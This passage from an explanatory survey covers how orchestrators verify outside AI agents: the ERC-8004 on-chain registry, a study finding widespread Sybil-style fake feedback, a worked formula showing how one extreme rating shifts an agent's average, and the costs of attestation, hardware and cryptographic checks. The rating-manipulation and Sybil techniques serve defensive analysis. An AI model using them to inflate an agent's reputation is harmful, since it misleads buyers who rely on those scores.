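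An orchestrator may not need the forecasts. In another test, on 500 questions that each required several facts, Agora scored 54.3 out of 100. A router that used past results on the most similar question instead of forecasts scored 54.1, and choosing at random scored 50.4. The same kind of router did clearly worse than Agora on AIME and MMLU-Pro, but Agora also used its planner in those tests.

### A public registry for agents that have never met

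MetaCogAgent and Agora learn from graded results that their operators collected. An orchestrator that meets an outside company's agent for the first time has no such log. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed keeping shared records on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls and whose past entries are very hard to alter. The system went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Its design has three registries:

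- **Identity:** each agent gets a permanent number and a link to a file that describes it. The file can point to the agent's A2A card.
- **Reputation:** customers post a number, with optional labels for what it measures and a link to further details.
- **Validation:** an agent asks an independent validator to check a piece of work, and the validator posts the result.

The identity registry has the same limit as a signed agent card. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft standard, states that it "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". The other two registries are supposed to supply evidence on both points.

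Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registry entry on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, of which 34,461 (20%) had feedback. No agent had an entry in the validation registry, because nobody had yet launched it on these blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
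| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with only flagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

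Most registrations were placeholders. On Base, about 7,600 agents had a valid file that listed a service, but over 28,000 had feedback. So at least 20,000 agents had feedback but no valid file listing a service at the end of the study, although some may have had one earlier.

### Signs of fake feedback

The registry blocks an owner's registered account from rating the owner's agent, but the owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. Creating many false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack.

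To look for such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. Some of these reviewers may be independent, since a currency exchange can fund the accounts of many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also rated long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than separate opinions. One reviewer on Base had rated a single agent 1,181 times.

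If all the flagged feedback is fake, only 6,036 agents, or 3.5% of those registered, have any genuine feedback. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged records raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so owners promoting their own agents can't explain all the flagged feedback.

At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* (2026) displays one such record, which gives an agent 80 points. Its only comment is praise for the way "they've standardized agent interactions" and a prediction that this will change the industry. The record would not help an orchestrator choose an agent to reconcile refunds.

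The numbers also measure different things. Some reviewers used a scale from 0 to 5 and others a scale from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, while hundreds of records contained an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme value can change it completely. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, a single rating of

$$(n+1)\,t - n\,m$$

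moves the average to any target $t$. For example, one rating of 445 lifts an agent with ten ratings from an average of 60 to 95.

Capping each rating at 100 would make this attack only slightly more expensive. Raising the same agent from 60 to 90 would take 30 perfect ratings, which would cost about eight cents at the typical cost on Base of \$0.0027 per rating. The typical agent has so few ratings that one perfect score is enough to raise it to 90.

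Its designers did not intend the plain average to serve as a trust score. They expected orchestrators to choose which reviewers to count, and other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist. They recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and feedback linked to a real payment or task. A median would limit the effect of a few extreme ratings, but it wouldn't help if all of an agent's reviewers were fake.

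In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that agents with more activity on Ethereum tended to have higher adjusted reputations. This doesn't show that they did better work, because fake reviewers and automated accounts also generate activity.

Even a good score doesn't show how much money a buyer should risk. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a network in which each participant sets a limit on how much it trusts those it knows. An attacker could create a thousand accounts behind one trusted contact, but together those accounts could draw on no more trust than others had extended to that contact. This caps the loss without anyone having to identify the fake accounts.

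### What different checks establish

The validation registry was meant to accept several kinds of evidence, including repeated runs and proofs of which program ran. The next table compares these kinds of evidence with three of Prakash's claim types, namely tests, past results and third-party attestations.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What could still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before hiring | The agent solved the test tasks | The real work is different, or the company changes the agent | One run per task, plus known answers |
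| Observed results | The agent succeeded at earlier work | The earlier work was easier, or nobody checked it properly | A check of each result |
| Third party's attestation | An outsider vouches for the agent | The outsider was careless or tested something else | A fee, which many buyers can share |
| Re-execution | The named model gives this output for this input | The model makes the same mistake again | Up to one more run |
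| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran on a protected chip | The program is bad at the task | Often a modest slowdown |
| Cryptographic proof | A particular calculation produced this output | The calculation gives a wrong answer | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times the ordinary computing time |

Tests before hiring work best with fresh tasks, because an agent could have memorised old ones. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) generate a new language puzzle for each encounter, but these puzzles show only that an AI agent is taking part. To test skill in the same way, the shop could invent refunds and bank statements with known answers, including some badly scanned statements.

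An attestation should be equally specific. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that a certificate for comparing products shouldn't cover paying for them, and that standards should be stricter for actions that can't be undone. On this view, a certificate for matching refunds shouldn't let an agent issue them.

Re-execution means running the same model on the same input and comparing the outputs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that most such methods require the model's weights, the full input and the random seed, which customers of a closed model don't have. Customers could therefore seldom check an outside company this way without its cooperation. Having another agent solve the task independently is a separate check that can reveal a wrong answer.

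Trusted hardware is a protected part of a chip that signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. The buyer has to trust the chip's maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites running times 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as normal, but these figures are for older image-recognition networks that are much smaller than today's language models.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a calculation produced an output without revealing the private data that went into it, and without anyone having to trust a chip. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token, which would be 40 seconds to 30 minutes for the same answer. Much of the difference arises because the 18-day estimate multiplies an 803-second proof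 by 2,000 tokens, although one such proof appears to cover about 2,000 tokens at once.

The proofs also usually cover a simplified, whole-number version of the model. FlashProve-Next warns that the real model can diverge from this version on long texts, in which case even an honest company can't produce a valid proof.

Checking a random part of the calculation takes less work than checking all of it. In one setting of *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the company proves 5 of 45 sections chosen at random, so it has an 11% chance of being caught if it falsified one section. If it falsified one section in each of 20 jobs, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 90%. Such checks therefore suit a long relationship better than a single important job.

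### Why proof of the program is not proof of skill

Suppose the database agent's owner proves that version 2.1 of its program read the shop's records and produced a list of matched refunds. If version 2.1 gets half of such jobs wrong, its wrong lists will have valid proofs too, so the chance that this list is correct is still 50%.

A proof is useful alongside a track record because it ties the record to a particular program. If version 2.1 passed the shop's test, the proof rules out that the company switched to a cheaper model for the real work, which a signed agent card can't do. But an agent also depends on its instructions, tools and data, so a proof about the model alone would not show that the agent had opened the right bank statements.

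### Delegating only work that can be checked

The remaining option is to check the result itself. Tomašev and colleagues make this a condition of delegation in their "contract-first decomposition", where the orchestrator keeps splitting a task until an available method can check each piece. The method can be direct inspection, an outside audit, a cryptographic proof, or a vote on the result by several agents, with a reward for those in the majority. A vote is weak evidence if the agents share a blind spot.

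The shop could split its refunds into individual matches and check that each has the right amount, date and reference number. This would catch a false match however confident or reputable the agent was. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, the orchestrator would also issue a signed record of what the agent completed and to what specification, which later buyers could use as evidence. Nearly all the feedback on ERC-8004 is not linked to such a record.

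The task of explaining why the totals differ is harder to split. The shop can check whether each proposed cause is real and whether the causes add up to the difference, but two errors could cancel out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that goals such as making a document accurate can't generally be reduced to one test. A strict rule against unverifiable work would therefore keep such tasks even from agents that could do them well. Splitting a task can also make the work worse, as it did for Kim and colleagues' Minecraft teams.

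Tomašev and colleagues recognise that some checks cost more than they are worth. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $L$ the cost of an undetected failure, and $d$ the share of failures that the check catches and the orchestrator can still put right. The check is worth its price if that price is below

$$(1-p)\,d\,L.$$

If a wrong reconciliation costs the shop \$50 and a check catches 80% of these errors, checking a reconciliation is worth up to \$8 when the agent succeeds 80% of the time and up to 80 cents when it succeeds 98% of the time. A good track record can therefore save money on checks, but the orchestrator has to keep checking some of the work to see whether the record still holds.

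*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* reduces the cost by starting with a quick, imperfect check and paying for a detailed inspection only when the first result justifies it. The shop might compare the totals on every job and have a person examine those that don't match, along with a few that do. Without examining some matching jobs, it would miss errors that leave the totals unchanged.

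Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when work is hard to judge immediately, the agent put down a deposit and the buyer have a fixed period in which to object. If the two sides can't agree, a panel of people or AI agents decides who gets the money. This avoids a full check of every job, but errors that surface after the deadline affect only the agent's reputation.

Competition could also push agents to skip checks so they can charge less and finish sooner. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose compulsory checks for some work, such as financial transactions and handling health data. They also warn that if thorough verification stays expensive, people with less money may have to rely on unchecked agents, so they want a minimum level of reliability for everyone.
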